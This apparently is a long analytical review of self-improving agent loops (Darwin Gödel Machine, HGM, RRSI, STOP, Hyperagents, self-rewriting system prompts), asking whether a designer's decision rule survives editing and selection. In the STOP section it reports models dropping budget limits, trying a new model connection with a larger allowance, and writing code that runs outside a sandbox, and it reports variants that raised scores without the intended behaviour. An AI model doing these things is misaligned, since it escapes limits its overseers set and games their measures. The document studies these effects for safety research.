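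The formula separates weak agents from each other much more than strong ones. A rise in score from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies s by 2.5, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 3%. Luck therefore matters a lot early on. An agent that has attempted only ten tasks can move from 0.2 to 0.3 by solving one more task by chance, which makes it 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as a parent.

### Whether the gains come from the edits or from the selection

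The DGM's scores could have risen because the model diagnosed failures well and fixed them, or because the loop kept building on edits that happened to help, even if the average edit did nothing. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) used the DGM's public logs to examine both explanations.

When the DGM bases an edit on a failed task, it draws that task at random from the parent's failures. If reading about the failure helps the models fix it, the child should solve the drawn task more often than it solves the parent's other failures. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it. For each edit, the measure is

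```
d = (1 if the child solves the drawn task, otherwise 0)
    - (share of the parent's other failures that the child solves)
```

The logs cover six runs, one on each of the two benchmarks for the full DGM, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive. In 145 cases, the child worked and had attempted the task drawn to prompt its edit. It solved that task in 12 cases, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of task made no difference. The children solved 8.3% of the drawn tasks and 11.6% of the other tasks their parents had failed, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, none of 23 children solved the drawn task.

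An eight-point advantage for the drawn task would have had an 89% chance of being statistically significant, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The edits also didn't detectably help with other failures in the same programming language or repository.

The failure logs may still have been useful, because an edit that helps equally with every failure has a d of zero on average even if it is useful. The DGM prompts o1 for a general improvement, and the coding agent that carries out the proposal is not given the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of a whole file.

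The average edit helped only slightly. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, children scored 1.1 points higher than their parents on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The run without an archive also tests the value of the average edit, because each working child replaced its parent regardless of score. That run started at 20.0% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 iterations. According to a calculation by He, this would be very unlikely if the average edit had added more than about half a point.

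To test whether selection could have produced the DGM's rise from such edits, he simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times. The simulated edits had true effects that averaged zero and varied as much as those of the real edits appeared to. The simulation used each run's actual rate of working children, an estimate of the noise in its scores, and the DGM's own rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

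| Run | Best score observed | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| Fixed editor | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

Selecting among edits that don't raise scores on average is therefore enough to reproduce the DGM's climb from 20% to 50%. The loop builds more often on the edits that turned out well, and their gains accumulate because children inherit most of their parents' advantages. If one parent scores ten points higher than another, its children score about 6.5 points higher on average.

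The simulation doesn't establish the actual cause. Its settings come from the same runs it reproduces, so it shows only that selection would be enough to produce their results. Edits with a small positive average effect could also fit the data. The simulation also covers only one system, whose models (o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are long out of date, and newer models may diagnose failures better.

The analysis also offers a different explanation for the DGM's lead over the version with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues attributed that lead to compounding self-improvement, but He found no sign that higher-scoring parents made better edits. They did keep producing working children, and did so more often than the fixed editor, which gave the selection more agents to choose from. The gap was wider on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, 75% of the attempts in the full DGM produced a working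 agent, compared with 23% when the starting agent made every edit.

On SWE-bench, the DGM sometimes gives the editor a goal that its designers wrote, such as reducing the number of empty patches. Every working child with that goal that attempted at least 50 tasks produced fewer empty patches than its parent. But many attempts never got that far, and counting all of them, 8 of 25 with the goal reduced empty patches, compared with 22 of 101 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Edits with any designer-written goal changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for other edits, so an editor can follow a designer's instruction without gaining an advantage in the loop.

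In a separate experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. These edits did target the failure, since the revised agent answered that question correctly in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points, because the revisions broke far more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. The outer loop therefore needs a retention rule to filter edits even when they respond to the right evidence.

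### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system, the HGM, scores an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

```
estimate(a) = passes in a's clade / (passes + failures in a's clade)
```

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tests and its two children passed 15 of 60 each, while agent B passed 24 of 60 and its two children passed 33 and 36. The DGM would give A almost twice B's weight, because A has the better score and both have two children. The HGM favours B because it pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives an estimate of 93/180, or 0.52, for B and 60/180, or 0.33, for A.

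The HGM chooses agents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when a clade has few test results, so a little-tested agent can be picked even when another has a higher estimate. The HGM also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, whereas the DGM tests every new agent on a set batch of tasks.

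On the two benchmarks, the clade estimate correlated with long-run improvement at 0.78 and 0.63, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that the DGM and another earlier system use. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM found an agent that scored 56.7%, and it outperformed the DGM with less than half the processor time.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions about rewrites as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew each clade's true long-run value. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. It also assumes that trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it is tested or what happened before. The HGM only estimates a clade's value, so the theorem is a reason to choose this quantity but does not guarantee how the system will behave.

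*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compares this kind of selection with two alternatives, using the same number of test evaluations for each. One builds on parents with high scores. The other rates each proposed edit before running it, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. It learns how to weigh these nine inputs from 96 trial edits. The table gives average held-out scores in percent over twelve runs.

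| Selection by | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (starting scaffold) | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Parent's score | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
| HGM's method | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Rating of the edit | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The HGM's method beat selection by the parent's score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Rating the edits did slightly better, but on HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the confidence interval for its lead over the HGM's method runs from −0.9 to +4.7 points. The rating takes an edit's content into account, but its weights come from test scores, so a change of decision theory would affect the rating only if similar edits had tended to raise or lower the score.

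The *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps the HGM's selection method and gives the editor better evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier systems usually base an edit on one failed attempt. Theirs can also compare:

- **one agent on two tasks**, so that the editor can tell a recurring weakness from an accident of one task
- **two agents from different lineages on the same task**, so that the editor can adapt what one did well for use in the other

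In the second kind of comparison, the editor reads both records and writes its own version of the useful behaviour, without copying code between agents. The system also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, so it can make such comparisons more often.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model and 200 test evaluations, the Mendel system raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the HGM reached 77.9%. Mendel reached only 74.6% without comparisons between lineages and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, its lead over the HGM was smaller, at 78.3% to 73.3%, or three tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the Mendel scaffold from the Polyglot runs scored 26.7% without further editing. The HGM's scored 13.3%, below the starting scaffold's 16.7%. Liu and colleagues caution that cost limited how many independent runs they could report.

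In the DGM, an agent inherits features only from its ancestors. Because the Mendel system compares lineages, a way of choosing actions could also reappear in a lineage that had lost it, or spread to one that never had it, if the editor considers it a reason for another agent's success.

### Rejecting edits that only fit the benchmark

A loop that reuses the same tasks many times can select edits that help only on those tasks. In a stress test by Gao and colleagues, a system accepted every edit that raised its score on 20 fixed question-answering examples, which also supplied the feedback for the edits. The average gain on those examples reached 24.44 percentage points, but the gain on 100 separate test examples was smaller.

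Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to prevent this with a method whose name is short for regularized recursive self-improvement. The editor may still change any part of the scaffold, but the loop restricts what it proposes and what survives:

1. **Fewer changes at a time.** A proposal may combine three or four changes early in a run but only one by the end, so that a gain is easier to trace to its cause.
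2. **A critic.** Another model call reads each edit before any test and rejects it if it contains answers, task names or other material specific to the benchmark, or if it adds code that does nothing.
3. **A noise floor.** The system first tests the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. A candidate may fall below the best score so far by at most that margin.
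4. **A cost rule.** A candidate may use many more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) only if its score rises enough to justify them.
5. **A pruner.** The system lists parts of the scaffold whose recent edits have brought no gain and asks the editor to delete them.

In one experiment, the system used a set of legal tasks to select edits, then ran the finished scaffold on three other benchmarks of professional work. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout.

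| | Legal tasks used for selection | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Loop without restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted loop gained 3.4 points on the tasks it selected for and only 0.6 elsewhere. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the tasks it selected for and 3.9 elsewhere. Xia and colleagues ran four earlier methods from the same starting scaffold, and two ended below it on the other benchmarks. In coding, RRSI gained 6.0 points on the benchmark it used for selection and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which it had not used.

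Its critic reads the edit itself, checking for benchmark-specific content and useless code. A new wording of line 6 is neither, so the critic would probably accept it, though it could in principle detect a change to the action rule.

### Why a benchmark may not protect a decision theory

None of these studies tracked what happens to a scaffold's decision theory in the outer loop, so we can only infer it. Ordinary programming tasks involve no predictors or copies, so the ten-line scaffold should score about the same whether line 6 contains the causal or the evidential question.

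A retention rule based on scores would then favour neither version. The DGM's formula gives two agents with the same α and n the same weight, even if their line 6 differs. The HGM would also count their passes and failures in the same way. Selection on a benchmark without predictors or copies therefore doesn't distinguish between causal and evidential forms of a rule.

The inference assumes that the model handles both questions equally well. If the model gave more accurate probabilities in reply to the causal wording, that wording would score higher for a reason unrelated to the merits of CDT.

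Wang and colleagues assume repeatable trials. This assumption rules out a predictor that bases its forecast on the results of earlier trials, because an agent's payoff would then depend on past events. It still allows a predictor that reads the version under test before each trial, which would favour one-boxing.

Under RRSI, an edit that leaves the score unchanged can still replace the current version if it saves enough tokens, and this can favour one decision rule over another. Suppose the scaffold considers three actions and four states. In the evidential form, it asks for each state's probability once per action and makes 26 calls to the model: two to list the actions and states, 12 for probabilities and 12 for payoffs. In the causal form, it asks for each state's probability only once and reuses the answers, so it makes 18 calls. Switching from the evidential to the causal form would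 cut the number of calls by 31% and could pass, while the reverse would raise it by 44% and would normally fail. The loop would therefore favour CDT in this scaffold just because it uses fewer tokens.

Some loops use other signals. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent rewrites its own repository, guided by records of its earlier attempts at self-improvement rather than by task scores. The editor's habits presumably matter even more there. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent supplies an extra signal and evolves along with the coding agents.

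### Drift and inheritance

If nothing in the loop favours either form, the designer's choice of decision theory is exposed to drift, the accumulation of changes that selection neither rewards nor punishes. Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of changing the form of the rule, independently of the others. The chance that the original form survives 20 edits is

```
(1 - 0.05)^20 = 0.36
```

The 5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

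| Chance of change per edit | After 5 edits | After 20 edits | After 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Only the edits between the first version and the one in use count, so a run of 80 iterations with many branches may involve far fewer than 80 relevant edits. A larger archive does not help on average because, although it may contain branches that still have the original form, nothing in the loop favors them.

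A later edit could also restore the original form by accident. If there are only two forms and each edit has a 5% chance of switching from the current one to the other, the probability that the scaffold has its original form after 20 edits is 0.56. With many more edits, this approaches one half and the designer's choice stops mattering. The long-run result then depends on how often the model switches in each direction. If an edit has a 5% chance of changing a causal scaffold to evidential but only a 1% chance of doing the reverse, the scaffold will eventually be causal about one sixth of the time.

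He's experiment with Qwen3-4B gives a rough idea of how long a rule can last when it has no effect on the score. The agent's instructions included a rule for answering navigation questions, which the agent did not follow. When the editor saw one specific failure, it deleted this rule in only 1 of 28 revisions. At that rate, the rule would have a 0.48 probability of surviving 20 edits. When the editor saw no failure, or saw only that the agent did poorly on one category of questions, it deleted the rule in 7 of 10 revisions. At that rate, the rule would be unlikely to survive two or three edits. The samples are small, and the model was editing written instructions rather than code, but the results suggest that instructions drift less when the system asks for focused edits than when it asks for general improvement.

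A line that affects the score has some protection. The same instructions included a line telling the agent to keep its reasoning short and end with an answer in a set format. When the editor revised the version without planted errors, it kept that line word for word in only 9 of 27 cases, even though it had been told to keep the format rules. Agents that lost the line scored 26 points lower than their parent on average, and those that kept it scored 4.9 points lower. A retention rule that compares scores would tend to reject the agents that lost the line, but it would not protect a line that determines only what the agent does in Newcomb's problem.

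A change that doesn't improve the score can spread faster than it would by drift alone, because a child inherits its parent's whole scaffold, including everything that came with a useful edit. Suppose one edit adds a good check for empty patches and also changes line 6 from the causal to the evidential question. If the check raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5, the new agent enters the DGM's archive with a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.12. The evidential wording then spreads through its descendants, although it contributed nothing to the gain.

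Biologists call this effect hitchhiking. It can also preserve the designer's original rule, if the useful edit occurs in a version that still has that rule. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, an early agent, number 24, introduced a change that many later agents built on. Any incidental feature of that agent had a good chance of reaching them too. Whether a decision theory survives may therefore depend on whether it was in the scaffold when a few important edits occurred.

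RRSI limits the number of changes in a proposal, which would make a harmful or irrelevant change less likely to enter along with a useful one. The limit would not separate a useful edit from changes the parent had already inherited.

### What a score says about the designer's intent

A designer might respond by adding tasks that reward the preferred decision theory. Selection would then act on the decision theory, but only through the score, so the designer's intent would affect the outcome only as far as the score captures it. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that some variants raised a score without showing the behaviour it was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, self-improvement could make the mismatch worse over successive generations.

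Newcomb-like tasks in the benchmark would reward scaffolds for taking one box, whether they followed a general decision theory or a special instruction for problems about boxes and predictors. A scaffold with the special instruction would get the same score as one with the general rule, but could still defect against a copy of itself in a problem with a different story.

Reading the edits would give more direct evidence. A critic like RRSI's could check each edit for changes to the action rule as well as for leaked answers, and reject any edit that contains either, whatever its score. The critic, like a human reviewer, would have to recognise which edits change the rule.

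## What happens when the model may edit the selection logic or its own instructions

The model can't edit the DGM's retention rule, so the DGM's runs can't show whether a model would keep that rule if it could change it. In STOP, the model may rewrite the entire improver, which chooses among candidate solutions and also chooses its own successor, so STOP's runs can show whether a model keeps a selection rule it is free to change.

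### Search strategies in STOP

STOP's seed improver returns the highest-scoring of several candidates. GPT-4 rewrote the search for candidates freely. Zelikman and colleagues found that its most common idea was beam search, which keeps the best few candidates and tries to improve each of them. GPT-4 also wrote:

- genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidates
- searches that improve a program one function at a time
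- bandit methods, which divide a limited number of trials among options according to how well each has done so far
- simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, and does so less often as the search goes on

Some of these were hopeless. Many of the genetic algorithms mutated programs by changing random characters, which almost always breaks them.

The rewrites changed how the improvers searched much more than how they chose the final candidate. Nearly all the rewritten improvers shown in the paper still return the highest-scoring candidate, either from the whole search or from its last batch. After ten rounds of rewriting, one improver kept the three best candidates and switched at random between cautious and adventurous sampling, but it still returned the top scorer.

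The simulated annealing program is the exception. Its rule for replacing the current candidate is

```
accept the new candidate if its score is higher
otherwise accept it with probability e^((new score - current score) / T)
```

T is a temperature that starts at 1 and falls by 40% after each of at most five rounds. If scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate that scores 0.1 less than the current one replaces it 90% of the time in the first round and 46% of the time in the fifth. The program keeps no record of the best candidate it has seen, so it can return a worse candidate than the one it started with. An improver with this rule could also replace itself with a worse one. STOP did not adopt every strategy that GPT-4 proposed, so this rule may never have controlled selection in a run.

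Improvers probably kept choosing the top scorer both because that is the obvious way to end a program meant to raise a score and because STOP scores an improver by the solutions it returns. An improver that returned poor candidates would usually get a low score, and the existing comparison would reject it.

That protection works equally well for a bad rule. Suppose the current improver has to choose between two possible successors:

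| Possible successor | Average score of the solutions it returns |
|---|---|
| Returns the highest-scoring candidate | 0.8 |
| Returns the lowest-scoring candidate | 0.2 |

Suppose an improver must choose between two successors, one that selects the highest-scoring candidate and one that selects the lowest. The first successor will itself score higher, so a maximising improver picks it and a minimising improver picks the other. Zelikman and colleagues note in a theoretical appendix that an improver that reproduces itself "may equally well be a minimizer" and that only the seed favours maximising. A selection rule can therefore be reflectively stable without being any good. In practice, minimisers would soon die out, because they would choose programs that crash, which score zero.

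When STOP used GPT-3.5 and most of the proposed improvers did harm, it could select one that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver is stable but useless. When given its own code, it returns that code unchanged, so progress ends.

The weaker models started at least as well as GPT-4. The seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's score then fell because its code, though based on reasonable ideas, was often too simple or wrong. Mixtral's score fell more slowly, in part because it made small and mostly harmless changes, such as rewording a prompt, improving the documentation or storing results for reuse.

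GPT-4's changes also tended to get smaller over the rounds, as it extended existing ideas instead of finding new ones. One exception was the ten-round improver's switch between cautious and adventurous sampling, which GPT-4 added only in the seventh round.

### Limits that the designers wrote into the program

STOP also provides evidence about rules that lower a program's score when it follows them. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on model calls into the seed improver's prompt, where the model could edit them. GPT-4 often left them out when it revised the improver, for the sake of "simplification". When nothing enforced the limits, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them scored higher, so the improver's selection also worked against the limits. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which the improver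 cannot rewrite. Even then, at least one proposed program tried to create a new connection to the model with a larger allowance.

In a separate test without selection, the researchers added a flag that makes the program run generated code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. They had each model write 10,000 independent revisions of the seed improver, then searched the revisions for signs of code that would run outside the sandbox.

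| Model | No warning | With a comment not to change the flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The comment made no statistically significant difference. Where the models explained the change, they gave reasons such as efficiency.

If each edit had a 0.42% chance of removing the sandbox flag, the flag would have a 92% chance of surviving 20 edits, compared with 36% in the earlier drift example, which assumed a 5% chance per edit. The budget limits survived less often because breaking them raised the score. A scaffold's decision theory is more like the sandbox flag, since changing it doesn't raise the score on ordinary tasks. But line 6 looks like any other prompt, so a model has less reason to leave it alone than a flag whose name describes its purpose.

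### Choosing parents in Hyperagents

In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the retention rule is fixed. Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which the model could rewrite the part that selects parents. Selection started out completely random. The rest of the loop stayed the same, but the newest agent now chose the parents:

```
latest  = the agent that joined the archive most recently
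parents = latest.select_parents(archive)
```

The researchers ran this version five times. In every run, the meta agent replaced random selection within the first few iterations with a variant of a rule called the upper confidence bound:

```
bonus = c · sqrt( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )
value = normalised score + bonus
```

N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number this agent has produced, and c sets the weight given to exploration. The bonus shrinks as an agent produces more children and grows slowly as other agents produce theirs. The system will therefore eventually select an agent it has rarely selected before, even if that agent's score is low.

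For example, take an agent with a score of 0.5 and four children, and another with a score of 0.3 and none. Let c be 0.2 and N be 10:

| | Score | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four children | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| No children | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The stronger agent is ahead. If it produces the next three children, its value falls to 0.61 while the weaker agent's rises to 0.62, which puts the weaker agent ahead.

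The rule comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines. The bonus reflects uncertainty in those problems because each pull improves the estimate of what that machine pays. In the agents' version, the score is the agent's own test result, which does not become more accurate as the agent has more children, so the bonus only spreads edits across more agents. The bonus would measure uncertainty again only if the score came from the children, as it partly does in the HGM.

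Later iterations added more parts. Some versions picked parents at random, giving agents with higher scores a better chance, and adjusted how strongly scores affected that chance. Others gave extra credit to agents that were recent, different from the rest or among the best, or raised the exploration weight by 40% when scores became too similar.

The additions did not clearly help. The table shows test scores averaged over paper review and robot rewards, where the starting agent scored 0.030.

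| Parent selection | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written and fixed | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, so the order could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings, and note that the runs did not consistently settle on one strong strategy.

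The set-up also gives a good selection rule no lasting advantage. The system always uses the newest agent's rule to pick the next parent, whatever that agent scored. Suppose agent 30 has an upper-confidence-bound rule and uses it to pick agent 2, which has few children and still selects at random. Agent 2's child inherits random selection unless the edit happens to change it. Because that child is now the newest agent, the system returns to random selection. A rule that gives neglected agents a turn will sometimes lead to its own replacement in this way. To last, it would have to favour parents that share it, which the formula above does not do.

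No run started from the hand-written rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would keep a rule that its designers had chosen with care. It shows that the model abandons an obviously poor rule, and it shows what kind of rule the model prefers. The hand-written rule is also of that kind. It uses the DGM's formula but sets the midpoint at the average score of the three best agents instead of at one half. The model might therefore have kept the rule's general form and adjusted the details, but this is a guess.

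The meta agents could rewrite their own instructions even in the main experiments. One later version of the instructions told the meta agent to analyse past results first. Another suggested fundamental changes, including to the agent's core reasoning, when more than five iterations remained, and bug fixes and conservative improvements when two or fewer remained. Under instructions like these, a designer's action rule would be most at risk early in a run.

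The meta agent also added a warning to itself that appeared whenever one answer dominated an agent's predictions, which in effect gave it a standing reason to rewrite the agent's action rule. In one case, a reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the warning, the meta agent rebalanced the reviewer, and its accuracy rose to 63%.

### Models that rewrite their own system prompts

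Unlike Hyperagents, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) uses no test scores to guide the edits. In its experiments, a model rewrites its own system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and tells the model how to behave. The prompt starts empty. In each round, the model drafts a new version, holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft, and then either adopts a draft or declares itself finished. It also leaves the next version a message explaining what it changed and why.

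Stroganov tested six models from 2024 and 2025 under three instructions. One set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to create a better version of itself, with "better" left for the model to define. Each model ran three times under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. A run normally ended after 20 versions unless the model stopped earlier.

| Model | Runs that stopped | Average final version | Test conversations per version | Drafts rejected |
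|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

The choice of model affected stopping more than the instruction did, but the instruction mattered too. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when given no goal, 9 of 18 when told to pursue happiness and 7 of 18 when told to improve. Grok-4 stopped in all six runs under the first two instructions and in none under the third, where its input length limit ended each run at version 18 or 19. GPT-5.1 always stopped when given no goal and never when told to pursue happiness. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, so one different outcome would change its stopping rate by 33 percentage points.

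Models that rejected more of their drafts tended to stop sooner. This correlation is partly an artifact of the measure, because any drafts a model writes before deciding to stop count as rejected. Gemini-3 Pro was an exception, rejecting 44% of its drafts but rarely stopping.

The models that kept going did so in different ways. In its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro adopted a series of personas, each of which began by criticising the last. In one run it replaced a weaver with a gardener, on the grounds that a tapestry does not grow. The same few personas recurred every four or five versions. In its improvement runs, Grok-4 mostly added to lists of virtues. One new version differed from the last only by the words "health literacy", which the model called "a genuine step forward".

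GPT-4o replaced words in the prompt instead of adding them. Stroganov extended one of its improvement runs from the limit of 20 versions to 101 to see whether the model would eventually stop on its own, and it did not. The prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words for most of that run. Across GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", "Adaptive" to "Dynamic" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described the change as a remarkable evolution.

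### Whether the new versions were better

To find out whether such edits made any difference, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated fresh answers under the old and new prompts. The same model, running on the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each. Stroganov showed it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same.

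The table covers edits to a prompt that the model had already written:

| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The table has no Gemini row because the model was no longer available. The Claude models stopped so early that they made only three such edits in total during the improvement runs, too few to support any conclusion. GPT-5.1's edits more often made its answers worse. Its prompts grew to about 2,400 words, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers from its earlier prompts.

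GPT-4o's row may reflect answers that were equally good, which would fit the changes in wording. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and a judge that always picked the first answer, or always the second, would produce the same row even if the answers differed in quality. Having another model judge the same pairs would help to separate these explanations.

Another 16 comparisons tested the first system prompt a model wrote for itself against no system prompt. The model's prompt was better in nine, worse in five and not consistently different in two. All nine wins came from the Claude models. Models therefore did not reliably improve their answers by writing their own system prompts.

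The models also relied too heavily on their tests, typically holding one conversation per test and treating it as decisive. Stroganov searched 631 explanations, evaluation notes and stopping declarations from the improvement runs for any sign that a model had considered chance variation in its own results, and found none. The statistical retention rules described earlier are meant to prevent this mistake.

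### Values that survive rewriting

The prompts changed a great deal, but their stated values stayed fairly steady. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in the first or final prompt in most of the nine runs. No model wrote a value favouring deception or power-seeking into its own prompt.

Stroganov tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty through every version. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one rewrite removed all the words for at least one of these topics. Some of these losses were only changes of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one of its happiness prompts from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed every word for helpfulness, but the model found no loss of ability in more than 15 test scenarios.

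The values also seem to come from the models themselves. Stroganov asked five of the six models about their values directly, with no system prompt and no rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers, though for some models the margin was small.

This suggests that a value can persist because the model keeps writing it back into its prompts. GPT-4o replaced much of its vocabulary in every round, so honesty can't have stayed in its prompts merely because the model left it alone. A designer's rule could persist in the same way if it matched the model's habits, but not if it went against them. If line 6 asked the causal question and the model tended to write the evidential one, any rewrite could make that change, and nothing would restore the original wording.

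The study measures values in the text of the prompts, which is a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-4o's text changed constantly, but the audit found no such change in its answers. In the ten-line scaffold, replacing "if you do" with "you learn that you did" reverses the choice in Newcomb's problem, although a count of shared words would show almost no change.

### Stopping and endorsement

A model can stop editing without having approved its current rule. It may have run out of ideas, its tests may be too weak to reveal a problem, or the instruction may have suggested that stopping was acceptable. STOP's accidental improver, for example, returned its own code unchanged without evaluating anything.

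Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to endorsing the prompt. In one run, after 19 test scenarios, it said it could find no clear failures and no changes that would improve its behaviour. That judgment covers only what the tests covered, and ordinary conversations would not reveal how a model chooses when somebody has predicted its choice.

A model that keeps rewriting its prompt may still preserve the rules in it. GPT-4o never settled on a wording in its 101 versions, but it kept the same structure and values for long stretches. A rule in that structure might have lasted as long as one in a prompt that Claude finished after a single round.

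One way to separate endorsement from inertia would be to start the same model from two different rules. Suppose half of the runs began with the causal version of line 6 and half with the evidential version:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each run keeps the version it started with | The model leaves the rule alone |
| All runs end with the same version | The model prefers that version |
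| Runs switch back and forth | The model has no settled preference, or doesn't notice the difference |

Neither Stroganov nor the Hyperagents team ran a test of this kind. Stroganov's prompts all began empty, and the editable Hyperagents runs always began with random parent selection, so both experiments measure what models write when they have nothing worth keeping. In all 54 of Stroganov's runs, the model wrote at least one new prompt, even when the instruction allowed it to do nothing.

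### Choosing what to keep without test scores

Stroganov's results might suggest that a loop without outside scores achieves little. The system that Ren and colleagues built, called ELITE, is evidence against that, at least for coding agents. It improves an agent's scaffold without running any new version on a benchmark task until the process is over. Each generation has four steps:

1. The model reads the current agent's source code and proposes several improvements. Each proposal has to name a specific limitation in the code and a way to fix it.
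2. The model implements every proposal separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. A fixed program discards versions that do not compile, lack a required interface or change files they are not allowed to change.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, decides which of their mechanisms work together, and writes those into the parent as a single change.

In the last step, the model looks for mechanisms that duplicate or conflict with each other, or that are incomplete or needlessly complicated. It doesn't rank the versions or choose a winner. The system then runs the new agent briefly through a stricter set of fixed checks to see that its tools and main loop work. If the new agent fails, the system keeps the parent.

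On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7%, a lead of less than one task, and the HGM reached 88.3%, a lead of less than two. ELITE needed about a ninth of the DGM's time and a third of the HGM's. Its performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the fixed checks on validity, so it cannot rely on the model's judgment alone.

ELITE had advantages that Stroganov's models lacked. Its proposals had to address a particular weakness in a program, and checks can catch a broken program in a way they can't catch a vague system prompt. The model also compared several changes to the same parent, whereas GPT-4o in the 101-version run moved from one draft to the next and never tested two versions on the same question in one round. The studies also used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

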